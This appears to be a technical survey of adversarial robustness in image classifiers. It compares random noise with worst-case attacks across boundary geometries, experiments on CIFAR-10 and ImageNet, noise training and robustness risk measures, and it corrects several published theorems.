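For uniform data with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first two probabilities are both above 0.999998, and the third is below 3.3 × 10^(−5). So nearly every input is correctly labelled and open to attack, but random noise with the same maximum length as the attack almost never changes the label.

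The last bound is loose. A normal approximation puts the error rate under noise at about 3.3 in ten million, only slightly above the rate of 2.9 in ten million without noise. Rare inputs on or near the boundary account for nearly all of this average, so it is a poor guide to a typical input. For an input at the typical distance of 0.05, Theorem 1 limits the chance of a changed label to about 10^(−625).

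Much longer noise does eventually matter. Sutton and colleagues describe the effect as persisting at δ = 2.5, which is 50 times ε. At this δ, the normal approximation gives an error rate of about 3% when n = 10,000. For a 256 by 256 pixel image with three channels, n is 196,608 and the rate falls to about 10^(−16). The error rate is low when ε is large compared with δ/√n.

All three theorems compare the classifier's output with the fixed true label. An input that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation therefore counts as open to attack in Theorem 5, with a perturbation of length zero, and usually counts as an error under noise in Theorem 6. Comparing with the classifier's label for the clean input instead would make little difference here, because the classifier mislabels so few clean inputs. The probability that noise changes the classifier's label is at most the error rate under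 noise plus the clean error rate, and this sum is below 4 × 10^(−5). For a less accurate classifier, the two comparisons could give very different results.

Theorem 7 shows that the gradient of a standard loss points exactly along the first axis, which is the shortest way across the boundary, so a common attack algorithm finds the best direction in one step. Theorem 8 shows that attacks carry over from one input to another. With probability at least (1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))², every perturbation that moves one input of a class more than γ past the boundary also moves a second random input of that class across it. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound exceeds 0.99999 for uniform data. Attacks carry over because the inputs all lie at nearly the same distance from the same plane.

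The model's weak point is the constant A. The condition on the data, which Sutton and colleagues call mild, becomes demanding in high dimensions. In the example, Theorem 4 guarantees nothing once A reaches about 545,000, the value for uniform data that occupy only one part in 545,000 of the ball. In 10,000 dimensions, even a concentric ball with radius 0.9987 has only about that share of the volume. One could restate the model with a smaller ball for that region, but not for data on a thin, irregular set. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a bound on A that suits them may be enormous. Theorem 1 needs no assumption about the data, so the rarity of harmful noise near a flat boundary is better supported than the claim that typical inputs must lie close to one.

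### When the gap between the classes closes

The two-balls model cannot show what happens when the classes touch, because at ε = 0 the balls coincide and the classifier is right only half the time. Sutton and colleagues therefore cut a ball of radius 1 in half along the boundary and move each half a distance ε away from the boundary, leaving a gap of 2ε between the classes. The same threshold rule then labels every clean input correctly for every ε.

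Theorems 18 to 20 cover this model and compare the output with the predicted clean label f(x) instead of the true label. The two labels agree because the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, so the results can be compared with the earlier ones. All figures below are for n = 10,000 and perturbations of length at most 0.1.

| Model | Clean inputs labelled correctly | Inputs open to attack | Chance that random noise causes an error |
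|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls, ε = 0.05 | above 0.999998 | above 0.999998 | below 3.3 × 10^(−5) |
| Half-balls, ε = 0.05 | 1 | above 0.999996 | below 10^(−624) |
| Half-balls, ε = 0 | 1 | above 1 − 10^(−21) | about 0.032 |

With the class gap, every input is at least 0.05 from the boundary, so no rare borderline inputs raise the average. Without the gap, about one noisy input in thirty gets a different label, and this rate does not fall as the dimension grows.

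A normal approximation gives the limiting rate. Multiply all distances by √n. An input's distance from the boundary then behaves like |X|, and the noise component towards the boundary like δY, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The label changes when δY > |X|. The pair (X, Y) is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, and the pairs that satisfy this inequality form a wedge around the positive Y axis, with an angle of arctan(δ) on each side. The wedge covers 2·arctan(δ) out of a full turn of 2π, so

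P(f(x+s) ≠ f(x)) → arctan(δ)/π.

At δ = 1 this is exactly 1/4. Sutton and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs and 10,000 perturbations and also found that the rate stays roughly constant as n grows.

Their Theorem 20 proves that the limit is above zero by means of a lower bound:

sup over p in (0, 1) of 2p(1 − Φ(√(2|log(1 − p)|)/δ)).

At δ = 1 the printed formula gives about 0.125, half of the true limit. But the factor 2p should be p, because the proof divides the volume of a cap by that of half the noise ball instead of the whole ball. The error is clear at large radii. At δ = 10 the formula gives about 0.77, even though symmetric noise around an input can cross a plane at most half the time. The corrected bound is about 0.06 at δ = 1 and 0.38 at δ = 10, below the true limits of 0.25 and 0.47.

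Theorem 19, the upper bound for a positive gap, has a similar error. The printed bound is ¼(1 − (ε/δ)²)^(n/2), but the proof adds two contributions that are each at most this large, so the constant should be ½. With ε = 0 and large n, the printed bound would contradict the arctan formula for every δ above 1. Neither correction affects the conclusion that the rate vanishes when there is a gap between the classes and persists when there is none.

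Sutton and colleagues conclude that the class gap hides the danger from random tests. This is right for noise of a fixed radius, but the reason is that without a gap (ε = 0), the inputs lie closer to the boundary as n grows. The median distance is about 0.67/√n, or 0.0067 at n = 10,000, so noise of radius 0.1 is 15 times as long as the shortest attack on the median input. If the noise were only twice as long as that attack, Theorem 1 would again limit the chance of a label change to 10^(−625). Random tests therefore reveal the danger in this model at ε = 0 because the classifier's margins are tiny compared with the noise.

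### Boundaries that are not flat

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the results above apply to them only if the boundary is nearly flat across the whole region that the noise reaches. That region can be much larger than the one an attacker uses.

Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R, with the clean input inside it at distance ε from the surface. In high dimensions, almost all of the noise is sideways, parallel to the nearest part of the boundary. Moving sideways also brings the input closer to the surface, and a sideways step of length δ leaves the sphere once δ² exceeds 2Rε − ε². With n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, about half of all draws change the label if R = 50ε, and practically all do if R = 25ε. For a flat boundary at the same distance, the fraction of draws that changed the label was 1.4 × 10^(−8).

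If the clean input is outside the sphere, the curvature has the opposite effect, making noise even less likely to reach the other label than with a flat boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* mentions an extreme case, in which some support vector machines (an older type of classifier) give one class only small pockets of the input space and the other class everything else. An input of the second class can tolerate random noise of any radius, because the pockets never fill more than a negligible fraction of the ball around it, however close one of them is.

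Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(n/m) rule still holds when the boundary's curvature is limited. To measure curvature, they find the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches a given boundary point and stays within one label's region. The smallest such radius over all boundary points sets the curvature, and for a flat boundary it is infinite. With n = 3,072 and a guarantee that holds with probability 80%, their proof requires a radius of at least 17 million times ε for purely random noise, but only 79ε if the attacker can search a random subspace of 250 dimensions. These conditions are sufficient, but the rule may also hold at much smaller radii. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates are very accurate for several deep networks, which suggests that the networks' boundaries are fairly flat near the images.

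Sutton and colleagues limit the slope of the boundary instead. Their Theorem 14 covers any boundary that is the graph of a function over a plane, if its slope is at most L. The bound decreases exponentially with n only if typical inputs are farther than about Lδ from the plane, so the slope must be below roughly ε/δ. For noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, this allows a slope of up to about one in ten. At slopes of 1 or more, the exponential term disappears, and the bound is little more than the share of inputs close enough for the noise to carry them to the boundary.

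A better proof could not remove this limit. Suppose the boundary is a cone whose tip is ε straight ahead of the input, and it slopes back past the input on all sides with L = 0.2. An attacker still needs a perturbation of about 0.98ε. But a sideways step of 10ε lands ε beyond the cone, measured along its axis, so with n = 3,072 nearly every random perturbation of that size changes the label. Sutton and colleagues say their conclusions largely hold for curved boundaries, but this is true only when the slope is within the limit.

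Bends in a few places raise the chance of a label change much less than curvature in every direction does. The boundary of a network with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, consists of flat pieces. If a label's region contains everything on the near side of k planes, each at least ε away, the chance of a change is at most k times the flat bound. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has up to 999 such planes around an input, and for n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε the chance is still below 10^(−4). The bound becomes uninformative only at about ten million planes. The argument fails for a sphere or a cone because it curves towards the input in every direction at once.

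Sutton and colleagues' measurements do not quite fit a flat boundary. In a typical two-class problem of theirs with n = 3,072, they drew 2,000 random perturbations per image, each ten times as long as the smallest attack found. About 40% of the attackable images changed label at least once, compared with the 0.02% expected if the boundary were flat and as far away as that attack. Either curvature or a weak attack could explain the difference. The attack algorithm searched along only one direction for each image, so it may have missed a closer boundary. A flat boundary at 0.63 times the distance it found would also give a 40% chance of a label change.

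### Adding noise to an attacked image

Because harmful perturbations are so rare, adding a little noise to an attacked image might seem likely to undo the attack. Sutton and colleagues write that adversarial examples near an image may occupy an exponentially small volume, so that a small but "appropriate" perturbation can make them harmless. They also write that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label, which seems to conflict with their first remark.

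The remarks are compatible if "appropriate" means deliberately chosen rather than random. An attacked input at distance a beyond a flat boundary is in the same position as a clean input at distance a on the other side. A chosen perturbation only slightly longer than a can move it back across the boundary, but by Theorem 1, random noise of radius δ > a does so with probability at most ½(1 − a²/δ²)^(n/2).

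However, a small correction is possible because the attacked input is close to the boundary, and this does not depend on the small volume mentioned in the first remark. The wrong label fills a tiny share of the ball around the clean input, but at least half of any ball around the attacked input.

The second remark does not hold for the shortest attacks. If an attack stops exactly at the boundary, about half of all random draws restore the original label, in any number of dimensions. An attacker can prevent this with a small extra perturbation. With n = 3,072 and noise of radius 10ε, lengthening the attack from ε to 1.54ε reduces the chance of recovery from one half to about 0.13%, and lengthening it to 2ε reduces the chance to 1.4 × 10^(−8). At 2ε, the wrong label is as stable under random noise as the correct one was before the attack.

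## Image classifiers under random noise and under attack

Sutton and colleagues looked for the gap between noise and attack in networks trained on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs. They trained a separate convolutional network to tell each pair of classes apart, so CIFAR-10's ten classes gave 45 two-class problems. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 images. These designs date from 2015 and 2014, so the results don't measure current systems.

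The test had two steps:

1. **Attack.** For each image that the network labelled correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss and moved the image in that one direction, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5. The shortest length that changed the label is the attack's size, ε.
2. **Noise.** They drew 2,000 points uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and used the same 2,000 for every attackable image, multiplied by ε and then by 1, 2, 5 or 10. An image counted as changed if at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed its label.

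The classifier labeled every test image correctly before perturbation, so comparing its label for the perturbed image with either its original prediction or the true label gives the same result.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Of these, open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
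| Of these, changed by noise at 2ε | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| at 5ε | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| at 10ε | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The first three columns are medians over problems that pair neighbouring classes in the dataset's numbering, with nine problems each for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST and five for the traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 results depend on which classes are paired. Over all 45 problems, the median at 10ε is 29%, and individual results range from 4.7% (deer and horse) to 58.8% (dog and truck).

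A low figure in the noise rows doesn't mean a network is safe, because the noise is scaled to the length of the attack. Attacks on the bird-and-cat network averaged 0.37 in length, compared with 1.25 for the aeroplane-and-automobile network. The noise added to bird and cat images was therefore weaker, and at 10ε it changed the labels of 6.8% of the attackable ones, compared with 40.6% for the other pair.

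The 40.57% is also a share of images, not of noisy copies. In one example, an attack of length 1.94 changed the label of a cat photograph without altering any pixel value by more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of length 19.41, which altered a typical pixel value by about 0.35, changed the cat photograph's label in 83 of 2,000 draws. Noise changed the label of an aeroplane photograph in 4 of 2,000 draws.

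Noise at 1ε tests whether the attack found the nearest point of the boundary. If it had, noise of at most the same length would never change the label. In the CIFAR-10 problems, the noise changed the labels of at most 0.26% of the attackable test images, but for one pair of traffic signs it changed 1.84%. For those images, the attack overstated the distance to the boundary. Its single direction may have been a poor one, or the image may have been much closer to the boundary than 0.02, the spacing between the lengths tried.

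Sutton and colleagues suggest that noise changed fewer ImageNet labels because the images have 150,528 dimensions instead of 3,072. This could explain why the rate was lower, but not why it was as high as 2.5%. If the boundary were flat and at distance ε, noise at 10ε would practically never change a label in so many dimensions. For noise to change labels that often, the boundary near those images must either bend or lie more than ten times closer than the attack found.

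### What 2,000 unchanged labels establish

If noise of a given radius changes an image's label with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. For N = 2,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0015. So if 2,000 draws produce no change, p is below about 0.0015 with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a change, and no number of draws can establish that p is zero.

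The test has a 50% chance of finding a label change when p = 0.00035, so the row for 10ε roughly counts the images for which p is above a few in ten thousand. For the remaining images, the test cannot distinguish p = 10^(−5) from p = 10^(−100) or from zero.

The confidence level applies to one image at a time. About one in twenty images with p exactly 0.0015 would show no label change in 2,000 perturbations, so a test on thousands of images will probably pass some that it should not. Reusing the same perturbations for every image, as Sutton and colleagues did, can also produce wrong results for many similar images at once if the set is unlucky.

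A bound on p gives a bound on the distance to the boundary only if one knows the boundary's shape. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, p < 0.0015 at noise radius δ puts the boundary at least 0.054δ away. After 2,000 unchanged labels at noise radius 10ε, this lower bound is 0.54ε, which is weaker than what the attack already suggested. A single changed label is more informative, because the perturbation that caused it is adversarial and no longer than the noise radius, and it shows that p is not zero.

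### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) stress in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if random noise causes any errors at all, an adversarial example is probably close to the input. Sutton and colleagues focus instead on how rarely noise causes errors when such an example is close.

They add Gaussian noise of size σ to each pixel value and count an error whenever the output differs from the fixed true label. If the error rate is μ and the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

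d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a length of about 5.54. An error rate of 1% at that length therefore implies an adversarial example 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps. Most images came close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest departure was in a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

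They also cite a theorem for error regions of any shape. If the region contains a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of it. This typical distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. But the theorem does not imply that the clean image is close to an error. Suppose that every point farther than 5.71 from the clean image is an error. Noise with σ = 0.1 then gives an error rate of about 1%, and a typical noisy image is about 0.17 from an error, but the clean image is 5.71 away. The claim that clean images have nearby errors therefore rests on the measurements. Ford and colleagues report one exception, a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training made more robust to small attacks without improving its performance in noise.

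The two accounts agree about the geometry but differ in their advice. Noise of length 10ε almost never reaches a flat boundary, while noise of length 24ε reaches it about 1% of the time, and the same formula gives both results. Sutton and colleagues call random sampling an inefficient way to detect attacks, but Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence report its errors in noise, since these are much easier to measure than the distance to the nearest attack. Ford's group tested several published ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to an attacker, and none improved performance in noise.

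Each piece of advice is right about a different test. Looking for a complete absence of errors under weak noise reveals little, but counting errors under stronger noise is efficient: with 2,000 draws and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, and the formula then gives the distance to within about 4%. The estimate holds only if the boundary is nearly flat. (Certificates from noise avoid that assumption by applying to a different classifier, one that takes a vote over noisy copies.)

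Noise changed more labels in Sutton and colleagues' tests than a flat boundary would allow. Ford and colleagues found a close fit with a many-step attack, which also suggests that the single-direction attack is part of the reason for Sutton and colleagues' result.

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the boundary comes close to an image only in "one or a few specific adversarial directions". More recent measurements suggest that there are many such directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then repeated the search for each image, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew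 slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. It also stayed small along random mixtures of these directions, although the measurements leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values.

The boundary must bend to produce this result. If it were a single plane and the first direction pointed straight at it, every direction perpendicular to the first would run parallel to the plane and never meet it. With ten classes, there could be nine planes around an image, but these could not produce 50 nearby crossings in mutually perpendicular directions.

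Because 50 directions are still few among 3,072, a random perturbation has about 13% of its length within any fixed set of 50 dimensions. That is 0.64ε for noise at 5ε and 1.28ε for noise at 10ε. If the networks in the two studies are similar in this respect, this may help explain why noise changed so many more CIFAR-10 labels at 10ε than at 5ε.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. The training method had a much larger effect than the architecture or the accuracy on test images.

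### Persistence

*Persistent Classification* measures how much noise can be added to an image before its label changes often. A label is (γ, σ)-stable if Gaussian noise of size σ leaves it unchanged with probability at least γ. The image's γ-persistence is the largest σ* such that its label is (γ, σ)-stable for every σ below σ*. Most of the experiments use γ = 0.7. At that value, an image at distance d from a flat boundary has a persistence of about 1.9d in any number of dimensions.

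The computation uses bisection to find a noise size at which the share of samples that keep the label crosses 70%. It starts with one noise size at which the label is stable and a larger one at which it is not. It then draws samples at the midpoint and counts how many keep the label. The midpoint replaces the smaller size if the label is stable there and the larger size otherwise, and the process repeats. If the share dips below 70% and recovers as the noise grows, the search may miss the first crossing.

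Persistence is measured against the label that the classifier gives the starting point, so an attacked image can be highly persistent in its wrong label. The averages below are comparable within a row but not between datasets.

| Network | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer, strongest regularization | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Digits, one layer, weakest regularization | 0.93 | 1.68 |
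| Digits, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Digits, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the larger networks, attacked images change label under much weaker noise than natural ones do. The pattern is reversed in the one-layer networks. *Persistent Classification* attributes this reversal to the large changes needed to fool these networks, which often push the image deep inside the wrong class.

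The persistence of an adversarial example therefore depends partly on how far past the boundary the attack went. Better evidence of a real asymmetry comes from following the straight line between a photograph of a goldfinch and an attacked copy that VGG16 labels as an indigo bunting. Persistence drops abruptly at the boundary, whereas a flat boundary would give equal values at equal distances on either side. According to the paper, the boundary therefore curves in favour of the natural image's class.

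With γ = 0.7, persistence is unaffected by any region that receives less than 30% of the noise, so it has little bearing on whether a label is almost surely stable. Raising γ towards 1 would make the measure stricter, but the number of samples needed would grow without limit.

Whether clean or attacked images look more stable can also depend on the strength of the noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and measures how far noise moves an image's internal representation rather than whether its label changes. The representations of attacked images moved slightly less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. A detector that treats instability as a sign of attack would therefore rate clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones if its noise were too weak.

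### Training with noise

If noise rarely causes errors, it gives a network few errors to learn from. Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of their CIFAR-10 networks, adding fresh uniform noise to every pixel value each time an image was used. The table gives medians over the nine problems for test images without noise.

| Largest change to a pixel value in training | Labelled correctly | Of these, open to attack | Mean attack length |
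|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.75% | 95.30% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.80% | 97.98% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.00% | 97.13% | 1.05 |

Accuracy fell by almost twelve points, and the share of images vulnerable to attack rose. Noise of about the same length drawn from a Euclidean ball gave similar results. Successful attacks were longer on average after training with the strongest noise, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network mislabels more of them, which removes them from the count.

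An image counted as open to attack if moving it along one gradient direction gave it a wrong label within a length of 5. The number of such images may have risen because training with noise made the gradient more useful for finding wrong labels, even if the boundary came no closer.

Ford and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did. They measured robustness at small fixed attack sizes, where moving the boundary slightly farther away counts as an improvement. Sutton and colleagues still count an image as "open to attack" even if the attack has to be twice as long. Ford and colleagues also found that noise remains difficult for a network trained on it. With σ = 0.15, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5%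 of noisy test images.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of 229 models on seven datasets, supports a one-way relationship. In most cases adversarial training improved performance under both noise and attack more than methods designed for noise did, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. The methods designed for noise preserved more of that accuracy but were less robust to attack. The reason may be the one that applies to a flat boundary. Once the boundary is more than about four times σ away, noise causes an error less than once in 30,000 draws, so training with noise does little to move it farther. Adversarial training keeps producing errors as long as the boundary is within the attacker's reach.

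### More pixels

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in subject matter and in the networks used, as well as in the number of dimensions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of dimension from the other two by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, with several architectures and defences, and attacked them all with a many-step gradient method.

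They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to attack 90% of the correctly labelled images. For the most robust network at each image size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and the largest images. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension grows.

The Euclidean distance rises even though the change per pixel falls. The distance is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values, and the number of pixel values grows from 12,288 to 480,000.

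| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.67 × 10^(−4) | 4.32 × 10^(−5) | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.16 × 10^(−4) | 5.68 × 10^(−5) | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, by generator | 7.11 × 10^(−5) | 3.08 × 10^(−6) | 0.93 | 1.2 |

An attack enlarged along with the image would become 6.25 times as long. The actual attacks became only 1.3 to 2.7 times as long, so attackers gained from the extra pixels.

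The study did not test random noise. If these boundaries are nearly flat, the chance that noise of fixed strength per pixel changes a label depends only on the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Such noise would then change labels less often in the larger images, while attacks on those images would be harder to see.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked an assumption behind many theorems on adversarial examples, that each class is spread fairly evenly over the input space. They estimated the volume of a box around each class, using rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies to get enough images, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. For classes this concentrated, the constant A in Sutton and colleagues' two-balls model would have to grow at least exponentially, and the guarantees would become vacuous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues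 leave open whether the trend they measured comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of image data or the networks.

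## Inputs that are labelled stably but wrongly

A classifier that gives every input the same label is worst-case epsilon-stable for every ε, but if there are two equally common classes, half of its labels are wrong. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* points out that such a network passes a noise test that compares its labels for perturbed inputs with f(x), its label for the original input. The paper instead scores whole networks against the true label y.

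Even an accurate classifier can label a single input stably but wrongly. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary, on the dog side. The classifier labels everything within that distance of the photograph "dog". A noise test that only checks whether the label changes gives the same result for this photograph as for a correctly labelled cat at the same distance on the other side.

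Someone who wanted to hide a classifier's error on a photograph would have to move the photograph across the decision boundary. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) uses the term "hypocritical example" for a correctly classified point within ε of a misclassified input. A "false friend" could use such points to make a flawed model look accurate during testing. The paper reports that they are easy to find in practice, which suggests that many real errors lie close to a decision boundary.

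### Prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, turn the two comparisons into risks for a whole distribution of inputs:

- **Prediction-change risk** is the probability that a random clean input x has some x′ within distance ε with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- **Corrupted-instance risk** is another name for adversarial risk, the probability that x has some x′ within distance ε with f(x′) ≠ y.

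(They prefer a third definition, error-region risk, which uses the correct label of x′ itself.)

The two risks treat a correctly labelled input identically, because f(x) = y. A mislabelled input always adds to the corrupted-instance risk, since x′ = x is already an error, but it adds to the prediction-change risk only if some perturbation changes its label. Therefore

corrupted-instance risk − prediction-change risk = P(the label is wrong and worst-case stable).

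This holds for any number of classes, and it means that the corrupted-instance risk is never the smaller of the two.

Diochnos and colleagues compare the risks on strings of random bits, measuring distance by the number of flipped bits. Their classifiers output 1 only if every bit in some chosen set is 1. Suppose there are three bits, the correct label is 1 exactly when the first bit is 1, and the classifier wrongly requires all three bits to be 1. One flip can change the classifier's label at 011, 101, 110 and 111, so the prediction-change risk is 4/8. The corrupted-instance risk is 5/8 because it also includes 100, where the correct label is 1 but the classifier outputs 0 and still does after any single flip. With two flips, 100 can become 111, so no error is stable and both risks are 7/8.

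Longer lists make the difference more serious. Suppose the correct label depends on 5 bits, and the classifier checks those 5 and 15 irrelevant ones. The correct label is 1 for one input in 32, but the classifier outputs 1 for only about one in a million. It is 96.9% accurate because it almost always outputs 0. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, its prediction-change risk for one flip is 0.002%, while its corrupted-instance risk is 3.1%. The average number of flips needed to change its label is about 10, compared with 2.5 for the correct five-bit rule. Checking the irrelevant bits makes the classifier four times as stable by this measure, but it also causes the classifier to mislabel nearly every input whose correct label is 1.

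### A hundred inputs

Consider a two-class problem with 100 test inputs, of which the classifier labels 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Some perturbation within ε can change the label of 5 of the correctly labelled inputs and 2 of the incorrectly labelled ones.

| Clean label | Can change | Cannot change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

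Worst-case stability is 93%, because 93 inputs keep the same label throughout the ball. Worst-case robustness to the fixed true label is 85%, because only 85 inputs have the correct label throughout the ball. The 8-point gap comes from the 8 inputs whose labels are stable but wrong.

Raising stability does not necessarily improve robustness. If further training made the two changeable errors stable but left them wrong, stability would rise to 95% and robustness would stay at 85%. If training instead corrected the eight stable errors, and the new labels were just as stable, stability would stay at 93% and robustness would rise to 93%.

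Abstaining when a label is unstable does little about these errors either. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) describes how to convert any classifier into one that abstains unless an analysis has proved its label stable. Even with a perfect analysis, the converted classifier would abstain on 7 of the 100 inputs and answer the other 93, 8 of them wrongly. Its error rate among answered inputs would be 8.6%, down from 10%.

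Accuracy after a perturbation depends on which labels change. An attacker who changes only the 5 vulnerable correct labels reduces accuracy to 85%. Changing only the 2 vulnerable wrong labels would instead raise accuracy to 92%, and changing all 7 would leave it at 87%.

### A formula for accuracy under perturbation

Liu gives a formula that predicts this accuracy from two numbers. Let A be the accuracy on clean inputs and A* the probability that a specified perturbation leaves the classifier's label unchanged. According to Liu's theorem, the accuracy Ã on perturbed inputs is

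Ã = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*).

The theorem states two conditions: every class is equally common in the data, and the classifier predicts every class equally often. Rearranging the right-hand side gives

Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*).

With two classes, a perturbed input gets the correct label if the classifier labelled the clean input correctly and the label stayed the same, or if it labelled the clean input wrongly and the label changed. The formula multiplies the probabilities as if errors and label changes were independent.

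Classification errors and label changes can be closely related. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 50 inputs from each of two classes, so that the data and the predictions are both balanced. If a perturbation changes exactly the 10 wrong labels, A and A* are both 0.9 and the formula gives 82%, but the accuracy on the perturbed inputs is 100%. If the perturbation instead changes 5 correct labels in each class, A and A* are the same as before, but the accuracy is 80%.

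An exact version for two classes needs a third number. Let q be the probability that an input's clean label is wrong and the perturbation changes it. Then

Ã = A + A* − 1 + 2q.

Liu's formula is the special case q = (1 − A)(1 − A*), which is 0.01 here. The two perturbations just described have q = 0.1 and q = 0.

The proof in Liu's appendix relies on an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. The proof starts from the probability of the perturbed label given the true class, splits it according to the clean label, and then drops the true class from the condition. The last step is valid if, among inputs with the same clean label, the perturbed label is independent of the true class. With two balanced classes and balanced predictions, adding this assumption makes the formula correct.

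Random noise will often violate the requirement, because inputs near a decision boundary are more likely than others to be mislabelled and to change label. Suppose each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 1.28 for one class and −1.28 for the other. A threshold at 0 labels 90% of the inputs correctly. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 changes about 23% of the wrong labels but only 5.5% of the right ones. Overall, 92.7% of labels stay the same. The formula gives an accuracy of 84.2% under noise, but the true value is 87.4%.

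With more than two classes there is another error. The appendix gives each wrong class the full weight 1 − A, although the probabilities of all the wrong classes together add up to 1 − A. Consider ten equally common classes and a classifier whose balanced predictions have nothing to do with the true class, so that A = 0.1. If a perturbation replaces every prediction with one of the other nine classes at random, A* = 0 and the accuracy is still 10%. The formula gives 90%. When errors and changes of label are spread evenly over K classes, and the independence requirement holds, the correct formula is

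Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*)/(K − 1).

For A = A* = 0.9 and K = 10, the corrected formula gives 81.1% instead of 82%, so the mistake hardly matters for an accurate and stable classifier. It does affect Liu's conclusion that greater stability lowers the accuracy under perturbation whenever A is below one half. In the corrected formula, this happens only when A is below 1/K, which is 10% for ten classes.

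Even without these assumptions, Ã differs from A by at most 1 − A*, because accuracy can change only at inputs whose labels change. If the label at almost every clean input is almost-surely epsilon-stable, uniform noise from the ball leaves the accuracy unchanged, whether it is 99% or 50%.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the name "robust error" for corrupted-instance risk and split it into two parts:

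robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For the 100 inputs, natural error is 10% and boundary error is 5%, which add up to 15%.

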